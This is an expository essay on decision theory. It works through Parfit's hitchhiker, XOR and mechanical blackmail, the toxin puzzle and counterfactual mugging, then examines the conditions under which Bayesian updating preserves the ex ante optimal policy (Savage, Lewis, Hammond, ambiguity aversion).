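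The hitchhiker must also know himself well. The driver can see only what the hitchhiker expects to do, so a hitchhiker who sincerely but wrongly expects to pay gets the ride and keeps his $1,000, which is the best result of all. Parfit excludes this by assuming that the hitchhiker would believe himself trustworthy only if he was, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that their agents can work out what they would do on arrival. Without such an assumption, the hitchhiker would do better by deceiving himself than by being willing to pay.

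Parfit did not think the case refuted the theory that a rational person aims at whatever is best for himself. On that theory, it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you, so paying on arrival is irrational. But the theory also implies that the motorist should become trustworthy if he can, even though he would then sometimes act against his own interests, because trustworthy people get home. Parfit thus judges the disposition rational and the act that comes from it irrational, and a causal theorist can do the same.

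Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, that is, to take an earlier step that fixes or constrains the later choice, then it is also rational to act predictably as though one had precommitted. Parfit denies this, so pointing out that the hitchhiker would gladly have precommitted does not settle whether paying after the rescue is rational.

### XOR blackmail

EDT and CDT both lead the hitchhiker to his death, but they part company over a letter about termites. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein described the problem in 2015. You have heard a rumour that your house has an infestation that would cost you $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether you would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

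- You have no termites, and you would pay on receiving the letter.
- You have termites, and you would not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. (XOR means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) Suppose her forecasts are perfect and the letter arrives.

Under EDT, you compare what you would learn from each act. If you pay, the first statement must be the true one, so your house is sound and you lose only $1,000. If you refuse, the second must be true and you lose $1,000,000. You therefore pay. Under CDT, you refuse, because paying has no effect on whether you have termites. If q is your probability of an infestation after reading the letter, the expected cost is 1,000,000q + 1,000 if you pay and 1,000,000q if you refuse.

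To compare the policies in advance, suppose that one house in ten has termites.

| Policy | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, pay $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $100,000 |

Refusing is $900 cheaper on average. If the chance of termites is t, the difference is $1,000 × (1 − t), so refusing is the better policy unless an infestation is certain. The chance of termites is the same under both policies. People who pay receive many letters because they get one whenever they don't have termites, and each letter costs them $1,000.

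This case complicates the one-boxers' argument from wealth. Of a thousand payers, 900 get a letter and lose $1,000 each, while of a thousand refusers, 100 get one and lose $1,000,000 each. Among people who get letters, the payers are much better off, but over all two thousand people the refusers lose less. A similar reversal occurs with glass boxes, where people who take both boxes are $1,000 richer than others who also see a full box, but far poorer on average. The answer to "Why ain'cha rich?" therefore depends on whether one counts everybody or only those who made the observation.

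The tickle defence, which relied on the smoker's self-knowledge, does not help here. Termites and a willingness to pay are unrelated until the letter arrives, and become related only because of how the predictor chooses who receives it. A woman who knows that she is the kind of person who pays can infer from the letter that her house is sound. But if she supposes that she will refuse, she must still conclude that it has termites, so she pays.

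The case counts heavily against following EDT after updating on the letter, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* goes further and treats it as fatal to EDT. An evidential theorist who chose a policy the day before would choose to refuse, because her policy is no evidence about termites. The fault therefore lies in combining EDT with updating, and the example alone does not show which to give up.

CDT recommends the best policy here, but it does so without considering policies. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if you ask a causal agent what would have happened if she had paid, she will say she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000. She is therefore imagining that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake.

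The same reasoning costs the agent money in another problem from Soares and Fallenstein, mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000, and once the program is running she cannot stop it herself. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once it is running, EDT and CDT both recommend paying $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. But an agent who would refuse faces the program only when the blackmailer wrongly predicts that she will pay. If this happens 0.09% of the time, the policy of refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for the policy of paying. Refusing is the better policy only if the error rate is below 0.1%, whereas the driver in the hitchhiker problem only had to predict slightly better than chance.

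### The toxin puzzle

Parfit considers whether his motorist could decide, in the desert, to keep his promise. The decision would get him home, so it seems in his interest. Parfit answers, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." The philosopher Gregory Kavka had published a puzzle about this difficulty in 1983. It grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, where a government may want to intend a retaliation it would have no reason to carry out.

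In Kavka's story, an eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. Once you have been paid, you are free to change your mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

The driver studies the hitchhiker's face only to predict what he will do, whereas the billionaire pays for the intention itself. Since your state of mind at midnight causes the payment, CDT agrees with EDT that you should form the intention if you can. But by the afternoon, drinking the toxin would make you ill for a day and gain you nothing. The puzzle is whether you can intend to drink it if you foresee that you will have no reason to drink it.

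Suppose the money is worth 100 and the illness is worth −10. Intending to drink and then drinking yields 90, intending to drink and then not drinking yields 100, and doing neither yields 0. Kavka held that a rational person can get neither 90 nor 100. She knows that not drinking will be better for her whether or not the billionaire has paid, so she knows she won't drink and therefore cannot intend to. The philosopher David Gauthier thought she could get 90 but not 100. In his view, if sincerely intending to drink is part of making her life go as well as possible, then the rational act in the afternoon is the best one compatible with that intention. She can therefore expect to drink, which lets her form the intention.

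Kavka's view of intention is plausible, since "I intend to come, but I know I won't" sounds like a contradiction. It is less of a problem for someone who isn't sure what she will do, because people often intend things they are only fairly likely to do. If she can't tell how she will feel tomorrow, she might collect the million and then not drink the toxin. You could also give yourself a reason to drink by betting a large sum tonight that you will, but that is a precommitment, and the puzzle is about what you can intend without one.

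The toxin puzzle has the same form as the hitchhiker problem if only people who will actually drink the toxin can form the intention to drink it. The money in your account then corresponds to arriving in the city, and the day of illness corresponds to paying the driver. If you can form the intention and later drop it without penalty, the best plan is to do that, and it will still look best in the afternoon.

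### Can the agent really be in that situation?

If the driver is a perfect judge, a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches the city, so it is hard to see what it means to ask whether he acts rationally once he is there. The forum post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* notes that supposing he is there contradicts the description of the problem, and that in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Mechanical blackmail with a perfect blackmailer seems even stranger. The advice to refuse is meant for someone who has already received a demand, but if she were going to follow it, the blackmailer would never have started the program.

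The post also shows how a small chance of error removes the contradiction. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver picks up anybody if the number is 1 but otherwise predicts perfectly. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay then reaches the city once in 10,000 times, so we can sensibly ask what he should do there. His policy costs $999,900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, yet EDT and CDT still recommend refusing on arrival. The conflict between the best policy and the best act therefore remains when every observation is possible. The statement of transparent Newcomb on LessWrong allows for error so that the contradiction is not a distraction.

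EDT can give an answer only if the predictor has some chance of error. If you see a full box and are certain that the predictor never errs, your probability of taking both boxes is zero. The probability of any outcome given that act is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant show that the same problem arises for any agent who calculates this way and is already certain of what she will do.

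The policies still make sense if the predictor is perfect. A programmer can test how a program responds to an input that it will never receive in use. Similarly, a predictor with a perfect simulation of you could show the simulation a full box, watch what it does, and then leave the real box empty. It can be true that you would take both boxes if you saw a full one, even if you never see one, and comparing policies requires only statements of this kind. *Perfect Predictor*, on the AI Alignment Forum, warns that it may be unclear what a perfect predictor is predicting in cases like the hitchhiker's. Specifying the observation and the response, as the two versions of transparent Newcomb do, makes this clear.

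A remaining objection is that an agent who sees a full box and trusts the predictor completely knows she won't take both, so to weigh that option she has to suppose something she knows to be false. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal agents have the same problem. With a perfect predictor, a causal agent considers outcomes in which she proves it wrong, while an FDT agent considers outcomes in which she would have seen something different. Both imagine things that cannot happen, so the objection gives no reason to prefer CDT.

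XOR blackmail avoids this difficulty. Even with a perfect predictor, people who would pay receive the letter when their houses are sound, and people who would refuse receive it when their houses have termites. Someone holding the letter could therefore be either kind of person. EDT leads her to pay, and that policy still has a higher expected cost when judged before any letter arrives.

In the table below, the EDT and CDT columns give the act each rule recommends after the observation, and the last column gives the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior.

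| Problem | EDT | CDT | Best policy ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, forecasting the response to a full box | Take both | Take both | Take one if the second box is full, both if it is empty |
| Transparent Newcomb, forecasting the response to an empty box | Take both | Take both | Take both if the second box is full, one if it is empty |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay |
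| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay |
| Mechanical blackmail, error rate below 0.1% | Pay | Pay | Refuse to pay |
| Toxin puzzle, if only those who will drink can intend to | Don't drink | Don't drink | Drink |

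## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a branch that did not happen

A hitchhiker who pays on reaching the city has already been rescued, but in counterfactual mugging the agent has to decide whether to pay for a benefit she knows she will never receive.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega, a predictor that never lies, tells you it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You had never heard of the game before.

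Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so the two policies are worth:

Paying when asked = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950

Refusing when asked = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = $0

Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. CDT recommends refusing because paying causes nothing good, and EDT agrees because paying isn't evidence of anything good. The best policy can differ from the best act even if Omega is fallible. If its predictions are correct with probability r, for payers and refusers alike, paying is the better policy whenever r is above 0.505.

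Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. You will never see Omega again, so you can't be building a reputation. The coin is deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, it lands tails in almost all of them, and practically no copy of you collects the $10,000. You also couldn't have committed in advance, because you first heard about the game after the coin had landed. With earlier notice, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 to a third party if you refused Omega, which would have made paying $100 the cheaper option after tails.

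### Who gets the benefit

Nearly every hitchhiker who pays on arrival was rescued because he was willing to pay. But the chance that Omega asks you for money is one half whether or not you would pay, because Omega's prediction affects only what happens on heads. Half of all payers therefore lose $100 and get nothing, and each of them would have been $100 richer if disposed to refuse.

As with XOR blackmail, the case makes sense even if the predictor is perfect, because Omega asks refusers for money half the time.

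Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls a problem "all-upside" if the person choosing gains by doing what her earlier self would have wanted, and "mixed-upside" if the gains go to other possible selves she no longer believes in. Counterfactual mugging is his example of a mixed-upside problem. A commenter objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both kinds of problem, and that the mugging is special because the person choosing still exists whatever she chooses. Demski agreed, and restated the difference as one between ruling out a possibility that is definitely worse and taking an uncertain gamble.

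If the chance of heads had been below 1 in 101, paying Omega would have been a bad policy even before the toss. Anyone who wants to justify paying after tails must therefore say which odds she is using and why she should still use them. This is even harder when the "coin" is an unknown mathematical fact.

The same structure can arise without a visitor like Omega. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice receives a card, either High or Low, and may show it to her opponent, Bob. Suppose that the two cards are equally likely, that Bob knows how Alice reasons, and that she loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's probability that the card is High. If Alice sees that her card is Low and shows it, p falls to 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob expects her to hide every card, p stays at 1/2 and she loses 25 cents.

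But if Alice shows every Low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she gets a High card. Showing only Low cards costs her 50 cents on average, while hiding every card costs her 25. When she hides a Low card, she gives up 25 cents to protect a secret she has only when her card is High. Demski and Garrabrant regard the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The game makes paying seem less strange, since people who want to keep secrets often have to stay silent even when they have nothing to hide.

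### Evidence about the coin

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use smaller sums and swap the sides of the coin. Their predictor asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it pays $100 if you would have paid on heads. With a fair coin, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. They then replace the fair coin with one of unknown bias, with every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" equally likely, and let you watch some practice tosses before the toss that counts.

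Suppose you see ten practice tosses and they all land heads. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the chance of heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 here. The next toss also lands heads, and the predictor asks for $10. Whether the best policy includes paying here depends on how the predictor would have decided whether to give you the reward if the coin had landed tails.

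It might consider only what you would have done after the practice tosses you actually saw. Let h be the chance of heads given those tosses. A willingness to pay then costs you $10 with probability h and gains you $100 with probability 1 − h, so it is worth having when

100 × (1 − h) > 10 × h, or h < 10/11

After ten heads in a row, h is 11/12, which is too high, so you should refuse. After only eight, h is 9/10 and you should pay. The break-even point is nine heads.

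Alternatively, the predictor might ignore which practice tosses you saw. It calculates your overall probability of paying, across all the practice tosses you might have seen, and gives you the $100 with that probability. Being willing to pay after ten heads therefore improves your chance of a reward after any practice tosses, including ten tails. Demski and colleagues conclude that you should pay and treat the coin as fair whatever you have seen, because its average bias is fair.

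You can compare the two predictors before any tosses by asking how much being willing to pay after ten heads is worth, whatever you would do after other runs.

| | Predictor considers only the tosses you saw | Predictor averages over all the tosses you might have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $0.83 | $0.83 |
| Expected gain | $0.76 | $8.33 |

The expected cost is $10 times the 1/12 chance of eleven heads in a row. If the predictor considers only the tosses you saw, the expected gain is $100 times the 1/132 chance of ten heads followed by tails. The averaging predictor predicts what you would do if the final toss landed heads, so it weights each run of practice tosses by its probability given that result. Ten heads then gets a weight of 1/6, and the expected gain is $100 times 1/6 times the 1/2 chance of tails.

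With the predictor that considers only the tosses you saw, your response to ten heads does not affect your reward after any other run of practice tosses. Those runs add the same amount to both policies and cancel, as the easy paper did when the student heard "hard", so you lose nothing by updating on the practice tosses. With the averaging predictor, your response to ten heads affects your reward after every other run, so updating leaves out most of the gain.

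An updateless rule therefore does not have to ignore evidence, even though it uses the prior to score responses to an observation. Demski and colleagues state that it behaves as if it had updated on a piece of information exactly when the predictor takes that information into account in reasoning about what you would have done. Neither predictor does this with the final toss. Each considers what you would do on heads even when the coin has landed tails, so the best policy never updates on that toss.

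### When both sides of the coin ask

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a variant from 2019, Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It tells you the result before you decide, then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
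| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the coin lands heads and you hold fixed what you would have done on tails, refusing leaves you $100 better off. The same reasoning applies if it lands tails. Someone who would reason this way on either result gets nothing, while someone who would pay on either result gets $9,900 for certain, whatever the odds of the coin.

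Some writers take this as support for paying in Nesov's case too. A common reason for refusing is that, when choosing, you should consider only branches consistent with what you know. In the two-sided case, someone who applies this principle strictly and treats her responses to heads and tails as separate choices ends up with nothing whichever way the coin lands.

But a person who refuses in Nesov's case can pay in this one out of self-interest. The two requests are almost identical, so paying on heads is good evidence that she would also have paid on tails, and her willingness to pay on tails earns her the $10,000 on heads. Under EDT, she should cooperate with her twin for the same reason. The evidence would be weaker if Omega asked for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, because she might pay one sum and refuse the other. She would then do better to choose a single policy for both results.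 That policy would still make her richer whichever way the coin lands.

No policy does this in Nesov's case, where the best possible outcome on tails is keeping the $100. The two-sided case therefore refutes the claim that excluded branches can never matter to a choice, but it gives little support to paying when the payer gets nothing back.

A side bet on the coin, made at even odds before the toss, brings Nesov's case closer to the two-sided one. A payer who bets $5,050 on tails ends up with 10,000 − 5,050 = $4,950 on heads and −100 + 5,050 = $4,950 on tails. Whatever a refuser bets, a payer can choose a bet that leaves her $4,950 ahead of the refuser on either result. This sure profit is available only to someone who knew about the game before the toss, and she could equally well have signed Nesov's contract.

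### The case for refusing

Refusers can accept that the policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss, but they deny that this matters to someone who knows the coin landed tails. One reader of Nesov's post wrote that he would have agreed to the deal when heads and tails were equally likely, but had no reason to agree once tails was certain. He also asked why he should keep an agreement he never made.

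Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. Forum writers often defend one-boxing with the slogan that rationalists should win, but LessWrong notes that the same slogan could be read as advice not to pay Omega. A one-boxer who acts as though she had committed herself in advance can expect to find a million dollars in the box, whereas someone who pays Omega for the same reason loses $100 and gets nothing in return.

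Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of an updateless agent as a utilitarian whose population consists of her own possible selves. She pays because doing so increases the total welfare of these selves, weighted by the prior. An agent who refuses can answer that a self who will never exist has no welfare to add. Caring only about what might still be actual is not obviously inconsistent, though such an agent will sometimes regret, before a toss, what she expects to do after it.

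Some commenters proposed versions with more extreme demands. In one, Omega would have given humanity an immense benefit on heads, and on tails it asks you to murder fifteen people. Someone replied that anyone who seems to be in this situation is more likely to have gone insane. This is sensible practical advice but avoids the question, because the problem stipulates that you know Omega is telling the truth. The example is also poor evidence for refusing. Most people who object to the murders would have objected to the plan before the toss too, so their objection has little to do with updating.

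Stories that favour paying have similar flaws. Another commenter imagines that only two tickets remain in a lottery, one of which will win $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Several readers thought you should pay him. But Bob spent his own money on your behalf and you will probably want favours from him in future, whereas Omega has done nothing for you.

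According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people will agree to pay if Omega regularly asks such questions. But if Omega returns every week with a new coin toss, a person who pays today may expect to gain later from being someone who pays. Nesov excluded this benefit by specifying that the deal is offered only once.

### A predictor that rewards refusers

If there could be a predictor that rewards payers, there could also be one that rewards refusers. A commenter on Nesov's post called it No-mega. It never asks you for anything, but predicts what you would have done if you had met Omega instead and Omega had asked you for $100 after the coin landed tails. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

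Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p.

Value of being a payer = (1 − p) × 4,950

Value of being a refuser = p × 10,000

Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. If the two predictors are equally likely, a policy of refusing is worth $5,000 and a policy of paying is worth $2,475.

Defenders of paying reply that the problem includes only Omega, so other predictors are irrelevant. They note that nobody answers the toxin puzzle by imagining a second billionaire who pays people for not intending to drink, and that with enough invented predictors one could justify any act in any problem. This is a fair reply if the question is only which policy is best in the problem as Nesov states it. But someone who actually met Omega would have to decide what else to include in her prior. She may say that she can disregard No-mega because she has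 met Omega and not No-mega. A refuser will then ask why she may update on having met Omega but not on the coin having landed tails.

The practice tosses suggest that the refuser is right to ask. No-mega's reward depends on how the agent would respond to Omega, just as the averaging predictor's reward after ten tails depends on how she would respond to ten heads. Her response therefore still affects the branch that contains No-mega, and she can't drop that branch from the calculation just because she is talking to Omega. To drop it, she has to argue that No-mega was unlikely to begin with.

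One reply in the forum thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* argues that, under updateless decision theory (UDT) with a sufficiently broad prior, you should pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. This claim has some support, since a full description of No-mega has to include a description of Omega's game, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses will give No-mega less weight. One can also imagine another predictor that rewards payers in the same roundabout way, which would roughly offset No-mega's effect. With Nesov's payoffs, Omega has to be only about twice as likely as No-mega for paying to be the better policy.

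Even so, the advice to pay now depends on how probable different predictors were before the agent had any evidence about them. In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) thinks we should give up CDT, but he finds it "extremely unclear" which epistemic position we should evaluate policies from, and which policy any such position would recommend.

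## When updating on evidence keeps a plan optimal

After hearing a weather forecast, people usually ignore the weather they won't have and choose the best act given the forecast. They do as well as if they had planned for every possible forecast the night before. Someone who updates in the same way when dealing with Omega gives up a policy worth $4,950. Two conditions explain why updating keeps the plan optimal in the first case but not in the second.

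### The two conditions

Let π be a policy, o an observation, and π(o) the act that the policy assigns to that observation. The ex ante value of the policy is a sum over observations, in which the agent multiplies the probability of each observation by her expected utility once she has made it:

V(π) = Σₒ P(o | π) × E(U | o, π)

This holds for every policy, with or without a predictor. Now suppose that:

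1. The policy does not affect the probability of any observation, so P(o | π) is simply P(o).
2. Expected utility after an observation depends only on the response to that observation, so E(U | o, π) is simply u(o, π(o)) for some function u.

The sum then becomes

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) × u(o, π(o))

Each response now appears in only one term, so the agent can choose the responses separately. P(o) is a fixed positive number, so the best response to o is the act a with the highest u(o, a). An agent who waits for the observation, updates on it and maximises expected utility chooses the same act. If she does this after every observation, she carries out the policy that was best ex ante.

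For example, suppose a market trader hears one of two forecasts, which are always right, before deciding whether to open her stall.

| Forecast | Probability | Value of opening | Value of staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
| Dry | 0.6 | 100 | 30 |

If she decides after hearing the forecast, she stays at home when it predicts rain and opens when it predicts dry weather. This is also the best policy she could choose in advance, with an expected value of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 100 = 72. She therefore loses nothing by waiting for the forecast, just as the student lost nothing by waiting for the lecturer's announcement.

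Now suppose it is her last day at the market and the manager can always tell which traders would open in the rain. If the day is dry, he gives those traders a better pitch, worth an extra 50. Always opening is now worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 150 = 98, and opening only in dry weather is still worth 72. But if she hears "rain", staying at home is still worth 10 more than opening. The chance of rain is the same under both policies, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 fails because her earnings on a dry day depend on what she would have done on a wet one.

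### Which condition each predictor case breaks

The next table shows how the agent's policy affects the chance of the observation in four of the earlier cases. The glass-box predictor is the one that forecasts the response to a full box.

| Observation | Probability if she would give up the money | Probability if she would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The hitchhiker reaches the city | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The second glass box is full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
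| The termite letter arrives | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Omega's coin lands tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hitchhiker problem breaks condition 1 but not condition 2. The hitchhiker's cost in the city depends only on whether he pays there, and if he is left in the desert, he dies under either policy. When he updates on reaching the city, he compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing. He ignores that his chance of reaching the city is 0.99 if his policy is to pay and 0.01 if it is to refuse. These probabilities account for nearly all of the difference between the policies' expected costs, which are $10,990 for paying and $990,000 for refusing. Updating fails in transparent Newcomb for the same reason.

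XOR blackmail violates both conditions. Being willing to pay makes the letter nine times as likely. It also changes what it means to receive no letter, which implies termites for a payer and no termites for a refuser.

Counterfactual mugging satisfies condition 1, because the coin is fair whatever the agent would do. It violates condition 2, because on heads an agent who would pay on tails receives $10,000 and one who wouldn't receives nothing.

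This classification depends on what counts as the observation. Suppose the agent never sees the coin land heads and learns only whether Omega has handed her $10,000. Being a payer then raises the probability that she observes receiving the money from 0 to 0.5, so condition 1 fails in the mugging too, and the sum still does not split.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the best acts to make up the best policy. If the driver were right only 50.01% of the time, the hitchhiker's policy would still affect his chance of a ride, but by too little to justify the fare. Refusing to pay would be best both in advance and on arrival.

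An agent can also apply the conditions to one observation at a time. According to Demski and colleagues, an updateless rule acts as if it had updated in a branch when its response there has a negligible effect on both the branches' probabilities and expected utility in the other branches. They add that Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, had noticed similar conditions in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*, a November 2009 forum post.

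Someone who always updates may reply that a problem which breaks condition 2 is unfair. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a problem is fair for an updateful rule if the payoff depends only on how the agent responds to what she actually observes. For an updateless rule, the payoff may also depend on how she would have responded to other observations. Counterfactual mugging is therefore unfair only by the first standard. That standard already assumes that only the response to the actual observation should matter, so calling the problem unfair is not an independent argument for refusing to pay.

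Outside predictor cases, the two conditions hold very widely. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* applies the same reasoning to natural selection, which acts on an organism's whole policy for responding to signals from its environment. The policy with the highest expected reproductive output chooses, for each signal, the act with the highest expected output given that signal. An organism with this policy behaves as if it updated by conditionalization, even though selection acts only on policies. The argument works for signals such as the first frost, which arrive regardless of how the organism would respond, but not for a signal from a rival that has already judged whether the organism would fight.

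### Deriving Bayesian updating from preferences

Leonard Savage built a similar separation into the foundations of expected utility theory in 1954. His sure-thing principle states that if two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event does not occur, an agent's preference between them should not depend on what those shared outcomes are. For example, if holidays in Cardiff and Amsterdam carry the same refund in the event of an airline strike, your preference between them shouldn't depend on whether that refund comes in cash or vouchers. An agent who maximises expected utility always satisfies the principle, because the shared outcomes add the same amount to each act's expected utility.

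Economists have used the principle to explain why people should update by conditionalization. Let f and g be acts, and let fEg be the mixed act that has the outcomes of f if the event E occurs and the outcomes of g if it doesn't. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, state two standard requirements on an agent who learns that E has occurred:

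- Dynamic consistency: she ranks f at least as high as g after learning E if and only if she ranked fEg at least as high as g beforehand.
- Consequentialism: if f and g have the same outcomes throughout E, she is indifferent between them after learning E.

Consequentialism here means that a choice should depend only on outcomes that are still possible. It is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of the same name.

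Suppose the agent maximises expected utility before she learns anything. She then ranks fEg at least as high as g when

Σ P(s) × U(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × U(g(s)), summing over the states s in E

The states outside E cancel because fEg and g give the same outcomes there. Dividing both sides by P(E) replaces each P(s) with P(s | E). By dynamic consistency, her ranking after learning E must match this one, so she must choose as if she had updated by conditionalization.

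Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proved a stronger result that doesn't assume expected utility. He derived both expected utility and Bayesian updating from axioms about preferences that draw on ideas including dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Hanany and Klibanoff regard dynamic consistency as the main justification for updating by Bayes' rule.

An agent who updates correctly can still abandon her best plan when she meets a predictor, as in counterfactual mugging. Let f be the policy of paying, which yields $10,000 on heads and −$100 on tails, let g be the policy of refusing, which yields nothing on either, and let E be tails. The mixed act fEg yields −$100 on tails and nothing on heads. It is worse than g, so an agent who refuses on tails satisfies the dynamic consistency axiom as stated.

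But nobody can adopt fEg as a policy, because nobody can pay on tails and have Omega treat them as a refuser on heads. Before the toss, the agent has to choose between f and g, which also differ on heads, so the axiom does not require her to keep the same ranking after tails. She can satisfy the axiom and still reject, after the toss, the plan she judged best before it.

Another reason the hitchhiker problem doesn't fit the axioms is that they require a single event E that the agent learns whichever act she has chosen, while the event a hitchhiker learns depends on her act. Suppose the states are "the driver judges correctly" and "the driver misjudges". Reaching the city then means that the driver judged correctly if the hitchhiker would pay, and that the driver misjudged if she would refuse. XOR blackmail has the same problem, because the letter means that the house is sound if the recipient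 would pay and that it has termites if she would refuse.

Savage's framework assumes both that the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act and that an agent can change her outcomes in one event without changing them in the others. The derivation of Bayesian updating is sound where these assumptions hold, but it does not support updating in predictor cases.

### A betting argument for conditionalization

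David Lewis devised another well-known argument for updating, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose a football fan thinks there is a 50% chance that the team's striker will be fit, and an 80% chance that the team will win if she is. But if he learned that she was fit, he would become only 60% confident of a win. A bookmaker who knows this can offer him three bets, each of which he considers fair when he accepts it:

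- Today, the fan pays $80 for a ticket that is worth $100 if the team wins. The bookmaker refunds the $80 if the striker is unfit.
- Today, the fan also bets $10 at even odds that the striker will be fit.
- If the striker is fit, the fan sells the ticket back for $60.

If the striker is fit, the fan loses $20 on the ticket and wins $10 on the side bet. If she is unfit, he gets his refund and loses the side bet, so he is $10 poorer either way. If his confidence would rise above 80% instead, the bookmaker can reverse the bets. The fan avoids this sure loss by planning to keep his confidence at 80%, as conditionalization requires.

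The fan could also protect himself by refusing the first bet if he foresees the last one, so the argument assumes that he decides on each bet without considering later ones. Weinstein (2010) shows that, in his setting, an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when nobody can construct such a trap against her. He also shows that an agent who only rarely departs from Bayes' rule can be made to lose only small amounts.

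None of this is an argument against paying Omega. Both conditions hold in the fan's case, because his policy doesn't affect the striker's fitness and the fan's winnings in each branch depend only on his bets there. An updateless agent would therefore also refuse to sell the ticket for $60. Judged before the news, a policy of selling at that price loses an average of $10 compared with keeping the ticket, since it loses $20 half the time. Lewis's argument supports conditionalization for betting on events that the bettor's policy doesn't influence, and both sides of the dispute over Omega can accept this.

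### Hammond's decision trees

Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem concerns decision trees, in which the agent chooses at some branching points and chance determines the outcome at others. The agent usually solves a tree by starting from the end. She finds the best act at each final choice, assumes that she will perform it, and works back towards the beginning.

Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, explains that this method of solving decision trees is safe because consequentialism lets the agent ignore parts of the tree she can no longer reach, and dynamic consistency ensures that she will follow the plan she arrives at. Hammond discovered that anyone who can always solve trees this way must, in essence, maximise expected utility, even in problems with a single choice.

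The theorem doesn't apply to the hitchhiker, although he maximises expected utility. In an ordinary decision tree, the probabilities at a chance point don't depend on the agent's later choices. The driver decides before the hitchhiker reaches the city, but the chance that she gives him a ride depends on whether he would pay once there. A tree that shows a 99% chance of a ride is wrong about anyone who would refuse to pay, and one that shows a 1% chance is wrong about anyone who would pay.

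### The same conflict without a predictor

The derivation also relied on expected utility, which gives a plan's value as a sum with one term for each observation. No such sum exists for people who dislike ambiguity (uncertainty about the probabilities themselves), so they can abandon their best plan even when both conditions hold.

*Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2010) gives an example based on Daniel Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. A cautious agent judges each bet by its worst case across every possible mixture, a rule known as maxmin expected utility.

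| A bet that wins on | Lowest chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Amber | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 |
| Amber or green | 1/3 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 |

She prefers betting on amber to betting on blue, but prefers betting on "blue or green" to betting on "amber or green". Adding green to both bets reverses her preference, so she violates the sure-thing principle. Many people in Ellsberg's experiment had the same preferences, presumably because they wanted to know their chances.

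Now suppose somebody draws a ball. If it is green, she wins $100 at once. If it isn't green, she learns only that, and then bets on amber or blue for the same prize. Before the draw, planning to bet on blue gives her at least a 2/3 chance of winning, and planning on amber gives her at least 1/3, so she plans to bet on blue.

She then hears "not green" and updates each of her priors by Bayes' rule. The chance of amber now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of blue lies between 0 and 2/3. Amber has the better worst case, so she abandons her plan. Her choice changes because ruling out green changes which possible mixture is the worst case, even though no predictor is involved and her preferences stay the same.

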